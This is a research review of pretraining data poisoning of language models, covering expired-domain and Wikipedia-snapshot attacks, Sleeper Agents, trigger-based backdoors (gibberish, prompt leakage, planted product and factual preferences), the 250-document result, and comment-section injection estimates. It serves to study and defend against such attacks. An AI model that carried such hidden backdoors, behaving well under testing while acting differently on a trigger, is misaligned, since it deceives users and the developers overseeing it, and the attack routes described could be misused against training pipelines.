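# Yiming Zhang's research on pretraining poisoning and the security of web-scale training data

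## 2023 to early 2024: What was known about poisoned training data

Pretraining poisoning is an attack on a language model through the text it learns from. Developers copy most of that text from the public web, where anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or put up a page, so an attacker may not need access to the developer's computers. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (October 2024), by Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University, Javier Rando of ETH Zurich and six co-authors, was the first direct test of whether an outsider who can only publish on the web can change how a finished chatbot behaves. Before that, researchers knew that outsiders could get content into very large datasets and that a harmful behavior, once inside a model, could survive later safety training. They had almost no evidence on whether content planted in pretraining data could cause such behavior.

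### Training stages and poisoning

A language model's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text collection that now runs to trillions of tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to turn it into a usable one. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts with good responses. Many then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to raise the probability of the preferred one. Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes responses and training reinforces those that score well on a measure of human preferences. The open model OLMo 2 7B, for example, went through SFT,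 then DPO, then a final round of reinforcement learning, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. A recent OLMo recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs, compared with trillions of tokens in pretraining. But post-training comes last, and developers choose its data with the chatbot's behavior in mind. It is therefore about equally reasonable to expect post-training to remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data or to leave most of them intact.

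Data poisoning means placing chosen content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it by the attacker's control of part of the training data. One form of poisoning creates a backdoor, a learned behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the model's input. For example, an attacker might get text into the training data in which nonsense always follows one rare phrase, which serves as the trigger. If the attack works, the finished chatbot answers questions about cooking or taxes normally but produces nonsense when a question contains the phrase. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find it by chance, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that typical evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason.

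Researchers usually state the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, the share of training tokens that the attacker supplies. A rate of 0.001% is one token in 100,000, which is still ten million tokens in a dataset of a trillion.

Attackers had poisoned deployed systems well before 2023. NIST's examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that went wrong in 2016 after less than a day of talking to Twitter users, and campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. The attackers exploited the fact that those systems kept learning from live input after release. By contrast, someone who wants to poison pretraining has to plant the text before the model exists, usually without knowing which pages the developer will collect.

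### Two ways into a web-scale dataset

By 2023 there was already a large research literature on poisoning, but most of it assumed that an attacker could alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an attacker could do this. They described two attacks and measured how much real data each could affect, without poisoning any public dataset.

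They called the first one split-view poisoning. Many image datasets are too big or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. They may not receive the images the maintainer saw. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys an expired domain decides what appears at the old addresses. This is a failure of data provenance, the record of where training data came from, who could alter it and whether it has changed.

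To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if every lookup failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. Then they worked out how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. Five of the datasets give an idea of the spread:

| Dataset and release year | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
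|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

The paper's text puts the share of each of the ten datasets that could be bought at 0.02% to 0.79%, which differs slightly from its table. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out during the research, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000. Collecting its images had taken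 nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

This attack only affects people who download the dataset after the domain changes hands. To find out whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as a dataset user only if the same IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests to them. By this strict count, they found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets, CC-3M and LAION-400M, for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack, and found no malicious case. The closest match was a domain reseller that had replaced the images with advertisements.

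All ten datasets consist of images, either of faces or with captions. The second attack matters more for language models. Carlini and colleagues called it frontrunning and studied it on Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a widely used open text collection. Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would rarely end up in training data. But developers train on snapshots of the site, which the Wikimedia Foundation produces twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later.

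### The 6.5% estimate

Carlini and colleagues wanted to estimate how much of English Wikipedia an attacker could poison this way. They thought it unethical to test this by vandalizing articles, so they used public edit records. They needed to know how precisely an attacker could predict when the snapshot process copies a given article, and how long bad edits survive.

On the first point, the researchers had to infer when each article was copied. The records show which edits made it into a snapshot and which came too late, which narrows the time to an interval. Predictions from one snapshot to the next were usually right to within about 30 minutes. Uncertainty in the inferred times added nearly as much again, so the researchers assumed an average error of up to an hour. On the second point, they took 18 months of edits, from January 2021 to June 2022, and identified reversions by the wording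 of editors' comments. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

An attacker can fail by editing too late, after the copying, or too early, so that a volunteer undoes the edit first. The estimate combines both risks. For each article it multiplies two numbers:

(1 − r) × b

Here r is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the latest moment the article could have been copied, and b is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest such moment and 0 otherwise. Both definitions assume the timing least favorable to the attacker. Averaging this product over all articles gives the share of edits that would reach the snapshot. The researchers repeated the calculation with edits somewhat earlier or later than the predicted moment, and the best timing gave 6.5% of articles.

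This figure is a modeled estimate, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged its weak points. They picked the best timing with hindsight. More importantly, an attacker who tried to edit millions of articles within a day would run into rate limits and bans, and the researchers doubted that anyone would reach 6.5% in practice. The estimate could also be too low, because they allowed only one attempt per article, while a real attacker could keep trying on a few chosen pages. Of the 35 smaller Wikipedias in other languages that they examined with the same method, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median was 8.2%.

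The estimate counts the articles that an attacker could get an edit into, not how much of the text the attacker would write. Zhang and colleagues later cited it as 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which is correct only if the attacker replaces whole articles of average length. In that case, the attacker's text would make up about 0.1% of the Pile. If the attacker adds a paragraph to each article, the share is far lower.

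The paper's reviewers at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected instead that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw in established security methods. The authors replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked such checks, and that three more had appeared without them after the paper was public. Their reply seems right as far as practice goes. By then they had already persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to publish checksums.

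A larger gap was what poisoned data does to a model, which Carlini and colleagues deliberately left to other work. They studied whether an attacker could get into the data. Their one experiment on effects used a CLIP-type image-text model, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. On a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each target, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a single model on the result. Six of ten attacks made the model assign a wrong label to a particular picture, and nine of another ten made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe. This is good evidence that tiny amounts of poison can matter, but the model they tested doesn't write text and had no post-training to undo the damage.

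### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether backdoors in language models survive safety training. They inserted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, then gave the models ordinary safety training, including SFT and RLHF. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of open problems, the safety training in most cases did little to remove the backdoor, and the backdoors of larger models resisted it better.

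A plausible reason is that safety training corrects a model's behavior on the prompts used in that training. If the trigger never appears in those prompts, nothing in the training directly penalizes the behavior it sets off. The model then behaves well on every test, and the developer has no particular reason to look further.

The result on model size concerns how well a backdoor lasts once a model has it, not how easily an attacker can create one. Evidence on how size affects an attacker's ability to create one was limited and mixed at the time. Anwar and colleagues cite one study of poisoned fine-tuning data in which larger models were more vulnerable to attacks on specific tasks but less vulnerable to a universal backdoor, one that unlocks harmful behavior of any kind. Another study, of poisoned RLHF data, found no substantial difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

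Zhang and colleagues later stressed a limitation of *Sleeper Agents*: all of the poisoning happened after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. They doubted that a real attacker could intervene between a developer's pretraining and its safety training. Companies often check their post-training data by hand and select it heavily. A web publisher has no control over that stage and can only contribute text to an enormous pretraining collection, after which the model learns from a great deal of clean text. Zhang and colleagues allowed that *Sleeper Agents* might still approximate the effect of poisoned pretraining, but they thought that learning from scratch may differ significantly from fine-tuning a finished model. *Sleeper Agents* showed only that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor if a model already has one.

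In April 2024, Anwar and colleagues wrote that no work had yet demonstrated poisoning of a large language model's pretraining data, though they thought such an attack was likely possible. Their open questions included what percentage of the data an attacker would need to poison, whether it matters if the poisoned data appears early or late in training, and whether a backdoor planted in one stage of training reliably survives later stages. They attributed the lack of answers mainly to cost. They estimated that a single pretraining run of the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, cost about $300,000 in computing at consumer prices, and a proper experiment would need a separate run for every attack and every poisoning rate.

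## October 2024: Poisoning models during pretraining

The cost problem that Anwar and colleagues described remained six months later, when Zhang and colleagues posted their paper on 17 October 2024. They dealt with it by training many models briefly instead of a few models fully. Zhang and Rando shared first authorship, and both worked at Meta as well as at their universities. Two co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the 2023 study of web datasets. In April 2025 Zhang and colleagues presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The experiments are the same in both versions, but Zhang and colleagues changed their explanation of one result, which affects how the paper relates to *Sleeper Agents*.

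### The experiment

The models followed the design of OLMo, a family of language models that Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released with their code and training data. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, OLMo's pretraining dataset, or about 5% of the full training run.

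They describe this amount as roughly Chinchilla-optimal, meaning about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. That is true only of the larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model got 25 tokens per parameter and the 7-billion-parameter model about 14, while the smallest got more than 160. The original 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, got about 350.

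The short training limited what the models could do. On eight standard benchmarks, the unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51%, compared with 63% for the original OLMo of the same size and 56% for the original 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Zhang and colleagues considered the loss small enough for their models to stand in for fully trained ones. That seems fair for simple behaviors but doubtful for behaviors that require a competent chatbot.

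In the main tests, the poisoning rate was 0.1%, or 100 million tokens per model. The researchers inserted the poison at random positions in the data, because an outsider cannot choose when a model trains on a given page. The attacker in this scenario also knows nothing about the model's architecture, tokenizer or post-training. The poison documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, since the aim was to change how a chatbot replies. Developers use different formats to mark the turns of a conversation, and an attacker has to guess which one the finished chatbot will use. The researchers deliberately used the formats of five other models, none of which matches OLMo's, so any effect on the finished chatbot had to carry over from one format to another.

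After pretraining, the researchers trained the models on clean data with SFT and then DPO. They used the OpenAssistant dataset to make the models helpful and HH-RLHF to make them safe, removing unsafe examples from HH-RLHF with an automatic classifier. They called an attack persistent if it left a measurable difference from an unpoisoned model after both stages. An attack that shifts only a few answers meets this definition, as does one that works on every prompt, so the size of each effect matters more than the number of attacks that persisted.

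The team planned to release 105 models, covering seven poisoning settings at five sizes, each saved after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO. That implies 35 poisoned pretraining runs, apparently with no repeats, so it is hard to know how much results would vary between runs.

### Three attacks that survived post-training

The simplest attack, denial of service, worked best. It makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here Llama-3-8B-instruct, and a value of 100 loosely means that the average token had a probability of 1%. The researchers point out that a website could use the attack defensively, by putting the trigger in its pages so that a chatbot that retrieves them cannot write anything useful.

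After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models by the same measure. Benchmark scores did not differ significantly between poisoned and clean models.

Context extraction means trying to make a model repeat the text it is working from, which may include instructions that a company wants to keep private. Attackers can often get this text without poisoning anything, by asking for it in the right way. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Daphne Ippolito, who also co-wrote the poisoning paper, tried hand-written requests on 11 models. For seven open models, they recovered 43% to 74% of the prompts exactly, and 68% to 94% at least approximately. A backdoor is therefore worth planting only if it works better than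 a hand-written request to an unpoisoned model, and the poisoning paper compares the two.

The researchers measured how much of the prompt leaked. They took the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the response, divided its length by the length of the prompt, and kept the highest score from up to ten responses. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the backdoor leaked more than the hand-written attack, and its leakage rose faster with repeated attempts. The hand-written attack leaked more in the 604-million-parameter model. The researchers also looked at samples from before post-training and reported that one model had reproduced a 50-token prompt exactly, although the output they print omits part of the prompt.

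Belief manipulation needs no trigger, so it can affect every user who asks about the subject. The goal is to make the model favor one product over a competitor's, or a false statement over a true one. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. For each pair, they had GPT-4o write 50 questions, each with one answer that favored the attacker's choice and one that did not. They used 40 of the questions for poisoning and kept 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the other.

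Poisoned models leaned toward the attacker's choice on both products and facts. The effect was much weaker than in the denial-of-service attack, and the researchers plot the increases on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points. They compared two prepared answers and did not check what the chatbot would write by itself. The result is decent evidence that a planted preference can survive post-training, but it doesn't show that a planted falsehood spreads to related subjects, because the test questions covered the same pairs as the poison.

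### Jailbreaking and *Sleeper Agents*

The remaining attack, a universal jailbreak, failed. It was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. The poison paired harmful requests with unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used a safety classifier to count the unsafe responses. Poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) mistakenly lists jailbreaking among the behaviors that persisted.

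This result appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, in which safety training mostly failed to remove backdoors. In the October 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues presented it as a contradiction and wrote that conventional safety fine-tuning "overwrites the backdoor." That would have meant that ordinary post-training can undo at least one dangerous kind of poisoning.

The ICLR version drops this explanation. According to the revised account, the models could not reliably produce the jailbreaking behavior even before safety training, so SFT and DPO had no working backdoor to remove. Complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer, and the models had not learned to give one from poisoning at a rate of 0.1%.

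The revised account fits the evidence better, though the evidence is limited. The researchers assessed the models' behavior before post-training only by reading samples. The jailbreaking sample they published already rambles, while those for context extraction and belief manipulation largely show the planted behavior. Even after post-training, the poisoned model often produced incoherent text when a harmful request contained the trigger, in one example with hints of unsafe content, where the clean model gave a safe reply. If SFT and DPO had erased the backdoor, the trigger should have made little difference. It seems more likely that the models had learned to associate the trigger with unusual output but lacked the ability to produce the kind the attacker wanted.

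*Sleeper Agents* started with capable models that already had a working backdoor when safety training began. Hubinger and colleagues also planted narrower behaviors, such as writing code with security flaws or printing one hostile sentence. Zhang and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to learn an open-ended skill from one token in a thousand, during a pretraining run a twentieth of the normal length.

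The two results are therefore compatible. The denial-of-service attack is a better comparison with *Sleeper Agents* because its poisoned pretraining data did create a working backdoor. SFT and DPO left that backdoor in place, which agrees with the *Sleeper Agents* findings.

### Lower poisoning rates

Because pretraining runs are expensive, Zhang and colleagues used only their strongest attack, denial of service, to look for the minimum effective poisoning rate. They trained models of all five sizes again at rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. At 0.01%, the results were similar to those at 0.1%. At 0.001%, or one million of the 100 billion tokens, the attack was still clearly effective after post-training.

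A wiki summary credited to Rando and Tramèr gives the poisoning rate as 0.001% but wrongly describes it as "1 token in every million" rather than one in 100,000. One in a million is 0.0001%, the lowest rate in the experiment, and the paper does not claim clear persistence at that rate.

The 0.001% result covers only one attack, probably the easiest to learn, because the model only has to recognize the trigger and producing random characters takes no skill. The result does not show that an attacker could plant a false belief or steal a prompt at that rate, since the researchers tested those attacks only at 0.1%.

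The experiment also cannot show whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned text or on the total amount. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a lower poisoning rate always meant less poisoned text. Souly and colleagues studied this question a year later.

### Could an attacker supply 0.1%?

Zhang and colleagues argued that a poisoning rate of 0.1% is likely practical, using Wikipedia as their example. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, and Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of the OLMo pretraining data at 4.3%. They calculated from these figures that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole dataset, nearly three times the rate used in their attacks.

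The 4.3% figure is almost certainly an error. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 4.3 *billion* of the dataset's 3,059 billion tokens, which is 0.14%. Groeneveld and colleagues count tokens differently and arrive at the same percentage. Developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia during training because they consider it high-quality text. A later version of the dataset includes it twice, according to the statistics that accompany the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma* (2023), but it still accounts for only 0.43% of the training tokens. The table applies the 6.5% estimate to each figure, and to the older and smaller Pile for comparison.

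| Dataset | Wikipedia's share | Attacker's share at 6.5% of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo's data, according to Zhang and colleagues | 4.3% | 0.28% |
| Dolma, according to Soldaini and colleagues | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Dolma version 1.7, with Wikipedia included twice | 0.43% | 0.03% |
| The Pile | 1.5% | 0.1% |

With the corrected share, Wikipedia alone would give the attacker less than a tenth of the 0.1% budget. The attacker would have to write about 70% of Wikipedia's text to reach 0.1% of Dolma. Even the corrected figures overstate how much the attacker could contribute, because they still treat 6.5% of articles as 6.5% of the text.

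The correction weakens the denial-of-service result much less. Poisoning 0.001% of Dolma would take roughly 0.7% of Wikipedia's text, well within the 6.5% estimate, although that is still about 30 million tokens. The other attacks are practical only if an attacker has other sources of poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues say their estimate could be too low because copies of Wikipedia articles may appear elsewhere in the data and because an attacker might reach other sites as well. Both points are reasonable, and web pages make up about 80% of Dolma, but the paper doesn't quantify either effect.

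### Open questions

The largest gap in the study was that the poison never went through a filter. Developers clean web text before they train on it, but Zhang and colleagues added their poison to a sample of Dolma that its makers had already cleaned. They argued that the documents for context extraction and belief manipulation would probably get past most filters because they are ordinary English. They thought a toxicity filter might catch some of the jailbreaking documents and a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish, depending on where the text came from.

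This argument does not account for repetition. The belief attack used 4,000 questions, 40 for each of 100 pairs, so its short exchanges could fill 100 million tokens only if each question recurred many times. Soldaini and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their web text by address, then by document, then by paragraph. That might have removed much of the poison, unless the attacker varied the wording. They cleaned Wikipedia more lightly, dropping very short pages but not applying the toxicity filter they used on web pages, so whether a text is checked can depend on its source. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) criticized earlier poisoning research for ignoring how poison interacts with such cleaning.

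The effect of model size also remained unclear. In the October 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues took the context-extraction result as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In the ICLR version, they limited the claim to context extraction and suggested that larger models may just be better at following instructions. They saw no clear pattern for the other attacks, which they thought might be because none of the models was fully trained. Their benchmark averages support that explanation. The largest model had more than eleven times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only four percentage points higher, so the experiment hardly tested what happens as models become more capable.

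Longer training could weaken a backdoor by adding clean text, or strengthen it because, at a fixed poisoning rate, it also adds poisoned text and produces a more capable model. Zhang and colleagues thought that a sufficiently capable model with enough poisoned data might learn the jailbreaking behavior after all, but acknowledged that jailbreaking through pretraining alone may be difficult in practice. Settling the question would take a nearly full-length training run, which few groups outside the large developers can afford.

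That is one reason for their last proposal, which builds on other researchers' suggestions. Developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones still work after post-training. The developer would be paying for the run anyway, and researchers could also test detection methods on these known backdoors. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues have since explored a related use, in which a dataset's owner plants a hidden behavior to find out later whether someone trained a model on the data.

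## October 2025 to July 2026: How many poisoned documents are needed and whether they enter the data

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that simple backdoors need a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, not a constant percentage of the training data. If attacks needed a constant percentage, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because developers tend to train larger models on more data. At the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used in their main tests, an attacker would have to supply a billion tokens of a trillion-token dataset. Souly and colleagues did not examine whether an attacker could get the poisoned documents into the data. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI estimated this in July 2026.

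### 250 documents

Souly's co-authors came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and included Rando and Carlini from the 2024 paper. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. To separate the effects of data and model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the optimal amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

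The attack was denial of service, as in the 2024 paper, but each poisoned document now began like an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, instead of imitating a chat. The researchers had the models continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model was the last to learn the backdoor with 250 documents, about three quarters of the way through training. It ended with an increase of about 240, while the others reached roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes learned the backdoor at about the same point and ended with similar increases. So 250 is probably not far above the minimum for this attack.

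The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the number of tokens a 0.1% poisoning rate would require.

| Model size | Training tokens | 420,000 tokens as a share | Tokens needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 12 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 40 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 million |
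| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 260 million |

The poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, yet the attack works about equally well. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. But extra clean text seems to matter little even when model size stays the same. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half, all or twice the standard amount of data. This may be because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more does little to correct the behavior.

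### Documents, tokens and other behaviors

The lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect was 0.001%, or one million tokens, more than twice the 420,000 here. The lowest rate they tested came to 100,000 tokens and had no clear effect, and 100 of Souly's documents, about 168,000 tokens, also failed. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on how many tokens are needed. They agree less well on the number of documents, because Zhang's poison consisted of short chats and a million tokens probably meant a few thousand of them. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured it before. Souly's documents were also all of broadly similar length, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters.

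A second set of experiments used a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, the researchers continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They defined the attack success rate as the share of outputs that changed language when the trigger was present. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

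The timing of the poison made little difference either. Four batches of purely poisoned text were enough for a high success rate, whether the poisoning started about a quarter of the way through Pythia's pretraining, halfway through or almost at the end. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each update, and four batches contain about 4,100 examples, many more than 250. Part of the gap may come from concentrating the poison in so few batches. The researchers found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained more of them, and they suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. The figure of 250 comes from testing one backdoor and one way of spreading the poison through the data.

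Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data to implant a jailbreaking backdoor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. The researchers fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results and found that the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the dataset size. That function is almost flat, but they caution that many other formulas would fit equally well.

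The jailbreaking result supports the revised explanation for why Zhang's jailbreaking attack failed. A model that can already write coherent answers learns to give harmful ones on cue from a small number of examples, whereas Zhang's models had to learn both skills from scratch. The result is weaker evidence about the danger from web publishers, who have no access to fine-tuning data.

### How far the result extends

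Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a small simulation, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor. But that training targeted the exact behavior the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor is unlikely to target it so precisely. The study therefore complements the 2024 paper's result on persistence but doesn't replace it, and neither paper showed that 250 documents leave a working backdoor in a finished chatbot.

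The pretraining tests also covered only simple behaviors. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviors such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviors, such as malicious actions by an AI agent, need more poisoned documents. The largest model tested was trained on 260 billion tokens, while current models often train on trillions. Nothing in the trend suggests that a larger dataset would protect a model, but the experiments did not test datasets that large.

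Counting documents makes sense for an attacker who wants to plant a specific behavior. For an attacker who just wants to make a model worse overall, the percentage still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a chosen fraction of the training tokens, ε, and measured the relative increase in the model's perplexity on clean text, Δ. Their results fit a power law:

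Δ ≈ C × ε^a

If the damage depended smoothly on the poisoning rate, *a* would normally be 2 for small rates, and doubling the rate would quadruple the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Much of the paper explains mathematically how such an exponent can arise. For the attacks in this literature, the main point is that a few hundred documents can create a backdoor but are far too few to noticeably degrade a model trained on billions of tokens.

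### Poison that does not contain the behavior

In all of these attacks, the training text contains examples of the behavior the attacker wants, so a developer could in principle search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues wanted a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt without either sequence appearing in the data. They used a separately trained model to work out how its parameters would change if it trained on the secret pair, then optimized other texts until training on them changed the parameters in nearly the same direction. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers could detect the secret in the largest model with a false-positive probability below 10⁻⁵⁵.

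Souly and colleagues cite this as a reason not to rely on data filtering alone. That argument is fair for filters that search for a known behavior, but weaker for general quality filters, because the optimized texts look like word salad and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The method also requires knowledge of the target model's architecture and tokenizer, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. For now, the work is better evidence of what models can learn than of what an outsider could do to a commercial chatbot.

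### Getting documents into the data

According to Anthropic, an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting poisoned documents into a training dataset, rather than the number needed. Zhang's team had relied on Wikipedia for that, and Wikipedia has become a very small part of newer datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model in the OLMo family, lists 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a pool of 9.97 billion (0.067%), and these sources supply 0.04% of the tokens in the final training mix.

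If an attacker could rewrite 6.5% of that text, the poisoned text would make up about 0.003% of the training tokens. That is a third of the corrected figure for the original Dolma dataset, which further weakens the 2024 feasibility estimate. But it is still about 160 million tokens, nearly 400 times the amount in Souly's 250 documents, so Wikipedia would be more than large enough for a simple backdoor. Timing was a bigger obstacle than volume here. The developers of Olmo 3 reused Wikipedia text from March 2023, so no later edit could have reached the model.

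The rest of the web is much larger. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, make up 97% of the documents in the same pool. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Victoria Graf and four colleagues asked whether an attacker could reach those pages through public comment sections. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

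For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text, short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of them. For the third, they ran the pages through filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Of the pages that reached each stage, 28.8% passed the general rules on length, repetition and the like, 40.4% passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% passed the quality classifier. Together that is 5.5%, and the whole calculation is:

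3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The researchers point out that either figure exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents.

The filters reject most pages because of content other than the planted comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, the pages did not pass significantly more often.

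### What the 0.13% means

The 0.13% is the probability for a page picked at random from Common Crawl. The large majority of those pages have no comments, so an attacker would skip them. For a page that already has comments, the probability is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 6,300 pages with comments to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, compared with the 100,000 to 1 million pages that Graf and colleagues calculated.

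Other corrections go the opposite way, and the comparison with Souly's 250 documents is the weakest part of the argument. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 of them total about 12,500. If the amount of text matters, about 8,400 comments would have to survive filtering to match Souly's total. The text run through the filters was also fluent English, whereas the 250-document threshold applies to a backdoor that produces gibberish. No one has shown that 250 short, fluent comments can plant any behavior in a model.

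The 3.4% is probably also too high. It includes every page where the researchers detected comments, but in their breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they survived filtering as often as the rest, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. An attacker could register accounts, but that takes more work and gives the site's operators more chances to notice.

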